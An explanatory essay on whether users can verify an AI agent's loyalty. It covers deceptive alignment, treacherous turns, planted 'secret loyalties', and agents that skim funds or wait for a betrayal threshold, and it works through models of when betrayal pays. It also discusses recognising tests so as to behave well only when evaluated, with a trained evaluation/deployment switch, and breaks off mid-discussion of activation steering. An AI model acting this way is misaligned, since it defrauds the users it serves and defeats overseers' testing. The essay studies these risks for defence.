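# Can a user verify that an advanced AI agent is loyal? Track records, hidden betrayal and mechanistic proof

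## What loyalty means and what a user can see

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts on someone's behalf, for example by trading shares, booking flights or disputing a phone bill. People give these agents money and authority and have to judge from outside whether the agents serve them. This is difficult because an agent that intends to serve its user can produce the same results as one that does so only for now.

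Suppose a user gives an agent 100,000 in savings to invest, and the balance grows by 1% a month. It reaches 112,683 after one year, 181,670 after five, and 330,039 after ten. The user sees only the account, which an independent broker holds, and the reports the agent writes about its own decisions.

One such product comes from Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage, which in May opened its platform to AI agents that customers bring from elsewhere. The customer funds a separate account, gets a notification at every trade, can watch an activity feed and the running profit and loss, and can disconnect the agent with a tap. In its disclosures, the company says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents. The customer is responsible for ensuring that the agent operates as intended. A later product page, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, lists approval of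 each trade as the default setting, which lets the customer stop a trade but does not show what produced it.

The independent broker matters in this example because a balance at an honest broker is real money, which rules out the kind of fraud Bernard Madoff committed. His investors had only his firm's word. *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (Bernard and Boyle, 2009) examines the record of Fairfield Sentry, a fund that passed its clients' money to him. The fund reported an average gain of 0.84% a month from December 1990 to October 2008, enough to turn $100 into about $604. The gains were fictitious. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) stated in its complaint against Madoff's lieutenant DiPascali that none of the strategy's supposed trades took place, though they filled millions of pages of confirmations and statements.

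Madoff's record was suspiciously steady. Its annual volatility, the usual measure of how much returns vary, was 2.45%, against 14.28% for the S&P 500 share index. When Bernard and Boyle simulated the strategy he claimed to follow, they got 10.72%. A record of exactly 1% every month would be suspicious too, so the 1% in the savings example is best read as an average of returns that vary normally from month to month.

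### Principal, agent, conduct, intent

The *principal* is the person or body whose interests the agent is supposed to advance, here usually the user. The term comes from law. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that US law recognises an agency relationship when one person agrees to have another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. The agent then owes a duty of loyalty, which means that everything it does within the relationship must be for the principal's benefit. The duty is that broad because no principal can write down every wish in advance.

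Software fits this frame badly because a program does not consent to anything, and the penalties that discipline a human agent do not work on it. Erickson (2026) notes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational AI currently owes its users no fiduciary duty, the legal obligation that requires a doctor or an investment adviser to act in the client's interest.

"Loyalty" can mean two things, and most of the difficulty comes from confusing them. An agent has *loyalty of conduct* if its actions serve the principal in the situations under consideration. It has *loyalty of intent* if it selects those actions because they serve the principal, so that it would still serve the principal when betrayal would benefit the agent. A claim about intent is a claim about what determines the agent's choice of actions. It doesn't require the agent to have feelings, but making it exact takes some work.

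Philosophers make a similar distinction about human loyalty. John Kleinig's *Loyalty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats loyalty as a disposition to persist in an attachment even when that means giving something up. It discusses George Fletcher's test, that the loyal refuse to follow a competitor who beckons. Kleinig doubts that loyalty always requires a rival, since a friend who gets up at two in the morning to fetch someone from a broken-down car is showing loyalty without one. On both views, loyalty shows when someone is tempted to leave or has to give something up to stay. An agent faces neither situation during sixty months in which good service is also its best option.

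Two agents could buy the same shares on the same days for five years for different reasons. One might pick them because they benefit the user, and the other because a bigger balance and a longer record will earn it wider authority, which it will then use for something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives a simpler example, in which the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and the lamp always comes on ten seconds later. A system that aims to press the button and a system that aims to produce light will both press it as often as they can. To tell them apart by their behavior, someone would have to change the situation, for example by unplugging the lamp.

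An agent can also intend to serve its user and still lose the money through poor judgement. There are therefore three separate claims about the savings agent: that it behaved well, that it will behave well, and that it intends to serve the user. The account is direct evidence about the first. Inferring the second from the account requires assuming that next year's situations will resemble last year's. The second could also be true of an agent with no loyal intent, if the agent never stood to gain from betrayal. A user who only wants the money safe cares about the second claim, and intent matters to that user mainly as a reason to expect good conduct in new situations.

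### Four ways to fail a user

The plainest kind of failure is incompetence. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) studied a subtler kind, in which an agent deals with a counterparty for its principal. In one of their examples, an agent selling a used car is told to keep the seller's minimum private. The buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, and the agent answers $12,000. Under a little time pressure, it then accepts $11,500 and mentions that the seller is motivated. The agent has no hidden aim. Li and Shi trace such failures to training that rewards deference to whoever is speaking. Of the 13 models they tested, nine failed the principal in under a fifth of runs, while three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing the principal's legitimate requests.

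Incompetence tends to show in results over time. A bad investor can do well for a while by luck, but can't control that luck.

A user learns of an open conflict of interest from a disclosure and could rarely infer it from the balance. For example, the agent's operator might announce that it earns commission on certain funds. Erickson would require such disclosures, so that a platform funded by payday lenders would have to say so when a user asks about small-business loans. The conflict need not involve an outside seller. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places it between user and developer, wherever engagement or retention figures shape how an assistant treats people. The paper adds that a developer can breach its duty even when no user comes to harm, in which case the user's results would not show the breach.

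An agent can also skim continuously or slant its advice. In Riedl and Desai's human example, an agent with orders to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 finds them for $9,000, bills the full $10,000 and keeps the difference. In their AI example, an agent finds an item at $425 and at $450 and picks the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. The user had set a limit of $500 and is content. Skimming leaves a trace, but only someone who knows what the results should have been can recognize it. If the savings agent earned 1.1% a month and diverted 0.1 percentage points, the user would still see a steady 1%, and after ten years would be about 41,600 short without having noticed. A user can detect this with an independent record of prices and executed trades, but not from the balance alone.

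In a delayed betrayal, an agent serves its principal well until it would gain more by turning on them. Until then, an accountant would find no shortfall or suspiciously smooth returns, because the agent really does earn the money. Madoff's scheme left clues because it was a fraud from its first month.

### What lies behind the reports

If results can't settle the matter, the obvious next step is to look at the agent itself. What is there to look at?

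The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make such systems. The core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units with a number, called a *weight*, attached to each connection. The weights determine what the network computes. In pre-training, developers run the network over vast amounts of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In post-training, they adjust the weights further by showing the network examples of good answers or by scoring its answers and reinforcing those that score well. No one writes the resulting rules by hand. Because the scores are mostly based on outputs, training also reinforces whatever internal process produced a good output.

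The weights normally stay fixed while the agent runs. The network takes in text, including standing instructions from the company that operates the agent (the system prompt), the user's requests, market data, and notes from earlier sessions that serve as memory. Each layer of the network turns its input into further numbers, called *activations*, which last only as long as the processing does unless someone records them. The network then produces text. Surrounding software converts some of this text into actions through tools, such as an order to the broker, and feeds the outcome back in for the next step. The same network that chose the trades also writes the monthly report to the user, so the report is part of the agent's conduct and needs checking as much as the trades do.

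| Layer | Who can normally inspect it |
|---|---|
| Training data and methods | The developer |
| Weights | The developer; anyone, if the developer publishes them |
| Activations | Whoever runs the model on machines they control |
| System prompt, tools, memory | The company that operates the agent; the user in part |
| Trades and reports | The user; the broker sees the trades |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several degrees of access. Black-box access lets an inspector choose inputs and observe outputs. White-box access also lets the inspector examine the weights and activations and retrain the model. Grey-box access covers the range between them, and "outside-the-box" access covers documents about how the developer built and deployed the system. The paper compares black-box auditing to judging software without reading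 its source code. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so an inspector can miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

The saver sees less than a black-box auditor, who can test an agent in thousands of invented situations. The saver observes only one run, over months of real use. Developers keep weights private for commercial and security reasons, though Casper and colleagues describe arrangements that let an auditor run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it. Publishing the weights would not help most users, because the file would contain billions of numbers with no labels.

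### Where the worry comes from

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagines decades in which better automation steadily reduces accidents, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. A research group then tests a far more capable system in a closed environment, sees cooperation and good judgement, and releases it. The AI cooperates while it is weak, increasingly so as it gets smarter, and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*. The safety trend is weak evidence that the AI is safe, because a capable system with other aims would have reason to produce it.

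His scenario ends in an AI taking over the world. The savings case requires only a moment when misusing the account would serve the agent's goals better than continuing to manage it well.

In one of Bostrom's variants, an AI has the final goal of making its sponsor happy, and at first it pursues this by giving helpful answers, being charming and making money. Then it becomes clever enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. Someone who could have read all its plans before that point would have found no plan to betray anybody, because the fault lay in the goal it had from the start. Searching a network for schemes is therefore not enough to verify loyalty.

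Bostrom did not explain how ordinary training might produce a system that bides its time. Five years later, Hubinger and his co-authors proposed a mechanism in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They called it *deceptive alignment*, meaning that a model behaves well in training because good behaviour protects some other aim from correction. Their toy example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own aim is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. It has five runs, and the trainers can modify it only after the first two. If it goes to B straight away, they correct its aim and it goes to A from then on, so it visits B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its aim and visits B in the remaining three. The second strategy gets it more visits to B, and during the first two runs it looks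 just like a robot that aims at A.

They set three conditions for this to happen. The system's aim must extend past the next round of modification, the system must have some model of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. The argument fails for an agent that doesn't meet all three. For example, a savings agent with no aims beyond its current task would have no reason to wait. This was a hypothesis in 2019. Anthropic has since studied models that consider whether they are in training before deciding how to behave, and *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* cites that work as closely related to its own subject.

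A *secret loyalty* is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately planted in a model, to advance the interests of a particular other party. An ordinary backdoor ties a fixed trigger to a fixed behaviour, such as inserting a certain flaw whenever a certain phrase appears. With a secret loyalty, the attacker supplies only a general goal, and the model works out what would help the hidden beneficiary and whether acting now is worth the risk of exposure. The result could be years of slightly slanted advice or a single late betrayal. Experimenters have begun planting such loyalties to see whether auditors can find them.

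The two origins give a user different things to suspect. An aim that arose by accident in training could be almost anything, and nobody knows it is there. A planted loyalty serves someone, so an investigator can work through a list of plausible beneficiaries. But the person who planted it may work for the developer, which controls most of the access listed in the table above.

### Evidence, verification and trust

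*Evidence* of loyalty is any observation that is more likely if the agent is loyal than if it is not. Five years of good results are strong evidence against incompetence but, without a benchmark, only weak evidence against skimming. They are no evidence against an agent that would have produced the same results while waiting to betray the user.

*Verification* requires more, namely a check that rules out the disloyal alternatives under stated assumptions and that the user or a party independent of the agent can carry out. *Trust* covers whatever the user accepts without such a check, including those assumptions. Assuming the broker is honest and its records are sound, the saver can verify the balance by reading it in the broker's own app, but not by reading it in the agent's monthly report.

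## Why steady gains are compatible with a later betrayal

Good results should usually make a user more confident in an agent, but how much more depends on the kind of disloyal agent the user has in mind. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this relationship exact.

### What sixty good months do to a suspicion

Suppose the user starts with a 5% suspicion that the savings agent is disloyal. Call this starting probability, the prior, *p*. Assume that a loyal agent serves well every month, and let *h* be the chance that a disloyal agent betrays the user in any given month if it has not done so already. After *n* clean months, the probability that the agent is disloyal is

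$$P(\text{disloyal} \mid n \text{ clean months}) = \frac{p(1-h)^n}{p(1-h)^n + (1-p)}$$

The term (1−*h*)ⁿ is the probability that a disloyal agent goes *n* months without betraying anyone. Because a loyal agent is certain to do the same, this term is also the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a clean record if the agent is disloyal divided by the probability if it is loyal. A ratio below 1 lowers the suspicion of disloyalty, while a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

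An impatient agent might have a constant 2% chance of betrayal each month, perhaps because it takes any opportunity that arises. The probability that it goes 60 months without betrayal is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 0.30, so five clean years cut the suspicion from 5% to about 1.5%, and ten cut it to about 0.5%.

If an agent is waiting for a threshold it has not yet reached, its *h* is zero and the likelihood ratio is 1 every month. A suspicion of 5% on the first day is therefore still 5% after five years. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited evidence of this kind could not single out one hypothesis.

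Incompetence is much easier to rule out than a later betrayal. Suppose monthly returns have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and an agent averages 1% a month over sixty months. That record is about 28 times as probable from a skilled agent whose true average is 1% as from an unskilled one whose true average is zero.

| What the user suspects, at 5% | Likelihood ratio after 60 good months | Suspicion after 60 good months |
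|---|---|---|
| No skill, only luck | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| Betrayal at random, 2% a month | 0.30 | 1.5% |
| Waiting for a threshold | 1 | 5% |

A sensible user suspects more than one of these at once. If the 5% is split evenly between an impatient agent and a waiting one, 60 clean months reduce the total to 3.3%, and the waiting agent's share of it rises from half to three quarters. No number of further clean months can bring the total below about 2.6%.

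A loyal agent may not be able to reveal its loyalty by being frank. Morris's *Political correctness* models an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but who the decision maker thinks might be biased. The adviser has a reason to lie, because an honest recommendation could look like bias and reduce the adviser's future influence. If the adviser cares enough about reputation, the advice conveys no information. A loyal savings agent might likewise avoid its own developer's fund in a month when that fund was the best choice. Loyal and disloyal agents would then look more alike because the loyal agent had changed its behaviour.

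### When betrayal starts to pay

Why would a disloyal agent wait? Four quantities are enough to answer this. Let *S* be the assets within the agent's reach, *q* the chance that an attempt to take them succeeds, *L* what the agent loses if the attempt fails, and *V* what continued service is worth to it. For an AI agent, *L* might be replacement or retraining, and *V* might be whatever its position lets it do for its own aims. Measured in the same units, betrayal beats continued service when

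$$qS - (1-q)L > V, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad S > \frac{V + (1-q)L}{q}$$

If *q* is 0.5, *L* is 100,000 and *V* is 60,000, the threshold is 220,000. At 1% a month, the savings account holds 219,477 after 79 months and 221,672 after 80, so betrayal first pays in month 80. After five years, an attempt is worth only about 40,800 to the agent, less than *V*. A user who reviews the record at that point will find nothing wrong, because betrayal won't pay for another 20 months.

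Good service raises *S*. An agent that earned 2% a month would reach the threshold in month 40, so in this model a more skilful investor becomes dangerous sooner. If the good results lead the user to trust the agent and add 1,000 at the end of each month, the account also passes 220,000 sooner, in month 48. *S* also includes anything else the agent can reach, so giving it permission to draw on a second account raises *S* immediately.

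Month 80 is only the earliest date at which betrayal beats serving forever. An agent that plans ahead would also compare betraying now with betraying later. Suppose *V* comes from a benefit worth 1,200 a month, and the agent discounts the future by 2% a month, which makes an endless stream of that benefit worth 60,000. Its best month to betray the user is then month 147, when the account holds about 432,000. A user who somehow knew all four quantities and stopped worrying after month 80 would have done so more than five years too early. An agent that discounted the future by only 0.5% a month would keep postponing betrayal for as long as the account grew at 1%, so its user might be in most danger when the growth slowed.

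This crude model treats *q*, *L* and *V* as fixed, and assumes that the agent can estimate them and has aims that outlast the current task. It still shows that a disloyal agent can turn without anything unusual happening inside it that day, because the same rule produces good service in month 79 and, for an agent that does not look further ahead, theft in month 80.

### Enemies who behave like friends

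Economists worked out much of this for human relationships in the 1980s. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. An enemy who wants to deceive benefits from being truthful at first, because accurate information and useful services build credibility. The enemy betrays the other person once the stakes are high enough to justify losing that credibility. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) describes two versions of the model. In one, chance sets the importance of each period's decision. In the other, a lender chooses how much to lend to a borrower who may be a friend or an enemy, and the loans grow gradually. The savings account resembles the loan version, except that it grows without the lender having to decide anything.

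In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) asked how much doubt others must have for a pretence of this kind to work. They modelled a chain store that faces potential rivals one at a time. When a rival enters, the store can either give way or start a price war that hurts both sides. If everyone knows that the store dislikes price wars, it cannot build a reputation for toughness. It would give way to the last rival, since there would be no later rivals to deter. The second-to-last rival can work this out and enters too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first.

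Kreps and Wilson then added a small probability that the store enjoys fighting. Now an ordinary store copies the fighter, because a single concession would reveal what it is. As long as both kinds of store would fight, watching a fight doesn't change a rival's estimate of the chance that the store is a real fighter. The likelihood ratio is again 1, but here that follows from the model instead of being assumed. If a rival would gain as much by entering unopposed as it would lose in a fight, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is a fighter is enough to keep rivals out while more than ten of them remain. The ordinary store reveals itself only near the end, when few rivals are left to deter.

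Their store pretends to be tough, not loyal, and Kreps and Wilson extend the idea to other reputations only in discussion. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, adapted it to a case closer to the saver's. A board fills a post for five periods and can appoint either a dull candidate or an effective one. The dull candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each period. The effective one is worth 1 when he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 when he follows the other. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the effective candidate shares its preference, so for a single period it would appoint the dull one.

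Over five periods the board appoints the effective candidate, and for the first three he follows its policy whether or not he is loyal, so the board's estimate of the chance that he is loyal stays at one in three. In the fourth period a disloyal appointee deviates half the time, so if he follows the policy the estimate rises to one in two. In the fifth a disloyal appointee is certain to deviate if he still has the post. The board's expected total is about 4.2, against 2.5 from the dull candidate, even though it was probably employing someone disloyal. It comes out ahead because the most it can lose in any period is that period's value, whereas the saver can lose the original deposit and everything the agent has earned.

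A disloyal adviser also need not rely on a single betrayal. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is unreliable. The public then has trouble telling a lie from an honest mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Investment advice is wrong often enough for lies to pass as mistakes.

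Bernard Madoff won people's trust with a record of steady gains, though his gains were false, unlike those of an agent waiting to betray its user. The essay *Don’t let people buy credit with borrowed funds* describes the feedback loop behind such cases, in which someone spends entrusted money on looking trustworthy and so attracts more money.

### How far a record and small stakes can help

The likelihood ratio is exactly 1 only while the balance is below the agent's threshold. If the user doesn't know the threshold, each new high in the balance rules out agents that would have betrayed the user at a lower balance. Suppose the possible thresholds are spread evenly between 100,000 and 1,000,000. After five years, with 181,670 in the account, the user's suspicion has fallen from 5% to about 4.6%. So the record is some evidence against waiting agents, but it covers only stakes the agent has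 already faced, and the user is worried about larger ones.

This suggests starting small, so that a disloyal agent reveals itself while it can do little damage. Watson (1999), in *Starting Small and Commitment*, studied partners who are unsure of each other and decide together how much to put at stake. In the best arrangements, the stakes start low and grow, and the partners' behavior quickly distinguishes the trustworthy from the untrustworthy. Two trustworthy partners can reach lasting cooperation however pessimistic they were at first.

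This is the most encouraging result for a user in this literature, but it depends on how fast the stakes rise. In Hua and Watson's model, a principal sets a stake each period. An agent that cooperates earns the stake and continues, while one that betrays earns *x* times the stake and ends the relationship. In their numerical example, full cooperation forever is worth about 10.5 times the maximum stake to the agent. About 38% of agents have an *x* below that and never need to betray. The rest have values of *x* between 11.5 and 30 and eventually must.

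Hua and Watson show several schedules consistent with these numbers. In one, every untrustworthy agent betrays in the first period, when the stake is small. In another, none betrays until period 30, when the stake reaches its maximum. The population of agents is the same in both, but 29 periods without betrayal make it nearly certain that an agent is trustworthy under the first schedule and provide no evidence of it under the second.

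The difference comes from a comparison each agent makes. Betraying now pays *x* times today's stake. Waiting one period pays today's stake plus the discounted value of *x* times tomorrow's. If δ is the factor by which the agent discounts one period, it prefers to wait whenever

$$\frac{\text{tomorrow's stake}}{\text{today's stake}} > \frac{x-1}{\delta x}$$

In the example, where δ is about 0.905, an agent with an *x* of 20 will wait if the stake is about to rise by more than 5%. A more patient agent will wait for a smaller rise. If an agent discounts by 1% a month and values betrayal at 200 months of cooperation, the threshold is about 0.5% a month. The savings account grows at twice that rate even if the user does nothing, so this agent would not reveal itself early.

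The user also has to stick to the schedule for raising the stakes. If the schedule is one where every untrustworthy agent betrays at once, a user who sees one clean period becomes certain of the agent and wants to jump straight to full stakes. An untrustworthy agent that foresees the jump will wait through the first period without betraying. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, found that this quick separation of trustworthy from untrustworthy agents fails when partners can revise their plans. People can show some restraint. Hua and Watson cite an experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2019) in which subjects who knew little about each other built trust when they had the option of raising the stakes gradually. It is less clear whether a saver would hold back 90% of the money for years from an agent that was outperforming everything else.

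Many agents run on the same weights, and some of them manage accounts well above 220,000. If none of those has turned on its user, the owner of a smaller account has some evidence about how the agent would behave at larger stakes. This evidence is good if each copy cares only about its own account. It is much weaker if the copies share an aim, because one theft would alert everyone and forfeit the prospects of all the other copies. Each copy's *V* is then the value of thousands of positions, so we would expect no thefts from the large accounts whether the agents are loyal or planning a later betrayal.

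### Serving because it pays

A disloyal agent can also go on serving forever. Hua and Watson call an agent "good" if continued cooperation is worth at least as much to it as betrayal, so it behaves loyally without any loyal intent. Salonen and Wiberg make a similar point about politics, where an attractive enough post may keep effective revolutionaries quiet for a very long time without changing their ideology.

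The saver can aim for the same result. With *q* and *L* as before, an attempt on the ten-year balance of 330,039 would be worth about 115,000 to the agent. If *V* has risen above that, perhaps because the agent gets more of what it wants as the account grows, betrayal would still leave the agent worse off. That is enough for a user who only wants the money kept safe, as long as the terms hold.

The threshold is likely to fall as the agent becomes more capable. If *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, with *L* and *V* unchanged, the threshold drops from 220,000 to about 78,000, which is less than the opening deposit. Capping what the agent can take helps, but a user who withdrew every gain and kept the balance at 100,000 would still be exposed once *q* passed 0.8. A more capable agent may also have less to lose from a failed betrayal, if it can carry on elsewhere, and may need less from the user. Each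 of these changes lowers the threshold, and none would be visible in the account.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers the extreme case of this problem. It allows that weaker AIs may keep their deals, but argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to, since nobody could punish it, and that the mature system is in effect a different party from the one that made the promise. Much of the essay's confidence comes from assuming a system able to overpower humanity, and a savings agent is nowhere near that position. But a smaller version of the problem arises whenever a developer replaces the model behind an agent with a more capable one. The user's five years of evidence show how the old model behaved, given the old model's chance of succeeding at a betrayal.

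Starting with a low-stakes trial has the same problem. The trial exposes agents that would betray the user for a small gain at their current ability, but an agent that holds back because it expects to fail will pass, and a year later it may expect to succeed. If the user stages a large temptation instead, an agent that recognises the test can pass that too.

### Where the 5% comes from

If good months do not change a user's suspicion that the agent is waiting to betray them, that suspicion stays where it started. The 5% used here is an assumption, and the decision depends heavily on it. Suppose three users have seen the same 80 statements but started with different priors, and that a waiting agent acts in month 80 with an even chance of taking the full 221,672. For the user with a prior of 5%, the expected loss that month is about 5,500, or two and a half times the month's gain. At 0.1% it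 is about 110, which few people would give up a good investor to avoid. At 50% it is about 55,000, more than two years of gains at the current rate.

Kreps and Wilson encountered this problem in game theory. Small changes in the players' initial beliefs had large effects on how their game went, and they suspected that a clever choice of the initial uncertainty could produce almost any result. They wrote that "nothing in the theory of games will help one" to choose that uncertainty.

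The same holds for the threshold model. It shows that a waiting agent is possible and that its record would look good, but it gives no reason to think that any particular agent is one. It also doesn't show how often training produces agents whose aims outlast the current task. A user who treats the argument as proof of likely betrayal has assumed a high prior from the start. To raise or lower the 5%, the user needs evidence other than the balance.

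## What behaviour can reveal when the agent may recognise a test

Besides checking the balance, someone who suspects the savings agent can test it by giving a copy of it a staged account worth far more than 220,000, without the visible safeguards, and seeing whether it takes the money. If it leaves the money alone, it may be loyal, or it may have noticed that the account was staged. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of loyalty when the agent is good at telling a test from real use.

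### Goals that fit the same conduct

Suppose someone weighs two bags together and wants to know the weight of each. A thousand weighings would make the total very precise, but the separate weights are not identifiable from it, because many pairs of weights add up to the same total. A single weighing of one bag alone would solve the problem, because it provides a different kind of evidence.

Inferring an agent's goals raises the same difficulty. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) studies how to work out what an agent is trying to maximise from its behaviour. Even an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation, and knows that it always chooses perfectly, can't narrow the possibilities to one. The observer can never rule out, for example, that the agent values all outcomes equally, because any behaviour would then be optimal.

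In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) dropped the assumption that the agent chooses well, so the observer has to infer its goals and competence together. The savings agent's trades fit both an agent that wants the user to be rich and invests skilfully, and one that wants to ruin the user but mistakenly chooses the most profitable option every time. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out such absurd ones, because some of them are about as simple as any explanation of the same behaviour can be.

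A user who only wants their money safe doesn't need to know an agent's goals if they know what it would do in every possible situation, since two agents that would always act the same way are equally safe. But nobody sees every situation. Testers can create new ones, for example by unplugging a lamp to find out whether a system presses the lamp's button because it wants light or just because it wants to press the button. This works only if the system treats the unplugged lamp as it would treat a real power cut.

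### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (February 2026) formalised this worry as a theorem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, which also circulates as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*.

In the theorem, a history *h* is a sequence of inputs and the agent's responses to them. A hypothesis θ fully specifies how the agent would act after any history. The agent may observe a signal *z* that is correlated with being tested, such as an odd prompt format, or share prices that don't match the day's news. The signal need not be reliable. The agent's policy, π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*), is the probability that it takes action *a* given the history and the signal.

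The theorem assumes that the tester sees the agent's behaviour only in a finite set of histories, that some possible agents can act on *z*, and that two possible agents, θ and θ′, act identically in every tested history but differently in at least one other. It follows that no test confined to the tested histories can tell θ from θ′.

The proof writes out the probability that a test produces a particular history *h*. In simplified form, summing over the possible signals, it is

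$$P_\theta(h) = \sum_z P(z)\times P(\text{inputs in } h)\times P_\theta(\text{responses in } h \text{, given } z)$$

The first factor is the chance that the test gives off signal *z*, and the second is the chance that the tester presents those inputs, given the agent's responses so far. Only the third factor, the product of the policy's probabilities for each response, can differ between agents. It is the same for θ and θ′ because they have the same policy in every tested history. So each possible set of results has the same probability for either agent, and repeating the test only produces more draws from the same distribution.

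The proof is short because its last assumption nearly contains the conclusion. If two agents act alike wherever the tester looks and differently elsewhere, the tester can't tell them apart, even if neither agent can recognise a test. Similarly, a finite series of load tests is consistent with a bridge that holds at every weight tried and collapses at one in between. Engineers trust the bridge because physics makes that behaviour implausible. We know much less about which untested behaviours are plausible for neural networks.

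Suppose testers draw 1,000 situations at random from real use and the agent behaves well in all of them. If it can't tell the tests from real use, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of such situations. But if a signal lets it recognise the tests, the same results may be no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

Santos-Grueiro simulated this on a ten-by-ten grid with fatal lava tiles. Guardrails always surrounded the bridge in test layouts but appeared only half the time in deployment. One agent avoided lava everywhere, while another took the safe path when it saw enough guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%. An agent that had only learned to navigate by the guardrails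 would also do well in the tests and badly without them, so an agent can fail outside the test without having anything like a plan.

To show that a language model can hold such a policy, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. The model chose the right label for every new prompt when the announcement used the wording from training, but in only 459 of 2,880 attempts (15.9%) when the announcement was reworded. Santos-Grueiro interprets the drop as a sign that good test results can depend on the surface form of the test.

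The breakdown of the answers suggests something less worrying. Two thirds of the attempts produced no valid label. Of the 960 that did, 959 gave the evaluation label, including 501 where the model was told it was in deployment. When the rewording disguised a test, the model never switched to its deployment label, but mostly failed to answer in the required format.

About 1,500 examples were enough to build this switch, so Santos-Grueiro argues that we can't count on training to favour simpler policies without one. The argument is fair, but someone deliberately trained this model to switch, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary training produces an unintended switch. Santos-Grueiro also states that good conduct does not imply deception. The theorem rules out certifying loyalty from tests of conduct alone, but it gives no reason to think disloyalty more or less likely.

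### How much the agent can tell

A second result in the paper limits how far conduct can differ between tests and real use. Let *R* be the regime, meaning test or deployment, and suppose the two are equally likely. The agent's action *A* can depend on the regime only through what the agent observes, *Z*. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, implies that the action can't carry more information about the regime than *Z* does. It follows that

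$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

Here *V* is the largest difference between the two regimes in the probability of any action or set of actions. *I* is the information that the agent's observations carry about the regime, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). It ranges from 0, when the observations carry no information about the regime, to about 0.693, when they identify it with certainty. The agent must behave the same way in both regimes if *I* is 0, but the bound allows any difference once *I* reaches 0.5.

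An agent that guesses correctly 55% of the time whether it is being tested has about 0.005 nats of information, which limits the difference between its betrayal rates in real situations and in tests to 0.1. If it betrayed the user whenever it guessed that the situation was real, it would reach that limit, but it would also betray the user in 45% of tests, as against 55% of real situations, so testing would quickly expose it.

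An agent that never misbehaves in a test has fewer opportunities to misbehave in real use, because it must act on a cue that appears in real use but never in a test. With 0.005 nats of information, such a cue can appear in at most about 1.4% of real situations. This limit holds however clever the agent is, provided *Z* includes everything it can observe.

Even so, 1.4% may be too high. If the agent faces a new situation every day, it will meet the cue about once every 70 days, and a single transfer can empty the account. Under the general bound of 0.1 alone, a user with 220,000 at stake could have an expected loss of 22,000 on a single decision, or about ten months of gains. The bound is most useful for harms that build up slowly, such as slightly slanted advice, where a small difference in conduct does little damage.

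Testers also have no direct way to measure *I*. They can train a program to tell test records from real ones, and its success shows that a cue exists, but if it fails, a better program might still find one. Cues also accumulate. An agent that has watched prices agree with the news for five years has much better evidence that its situation is real than it had on the first day.

The waiting agent from the threshold model does not need to recognise tests, because it can judge from the account balance whether betrayal is worthwhile. If test balances never exceed 180,000 and the real account reaches 400,000, the agent can see the difference and serve well in every test without suspecting that it is being tested.

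### What happens when a model stops noticing the test

The empirical question of whether models act on such cues drew wide attention in 2025 because of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested it, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic investigated by altering the model's activations, a technique called *activation steering*. It can start from pairs of texts that differ in one respect. *Tim Hua's Shortform* gives the example of a scenario introduced as fiction in one text and as real in the other. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's gives a list of numbers, called a direction, that roughly represents the difference. Researchers can then subtract a multiple of that direction while the model works on a new task, which weakens whatever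 the direction represents. Anthropic also took directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into components that are easier to interpret.

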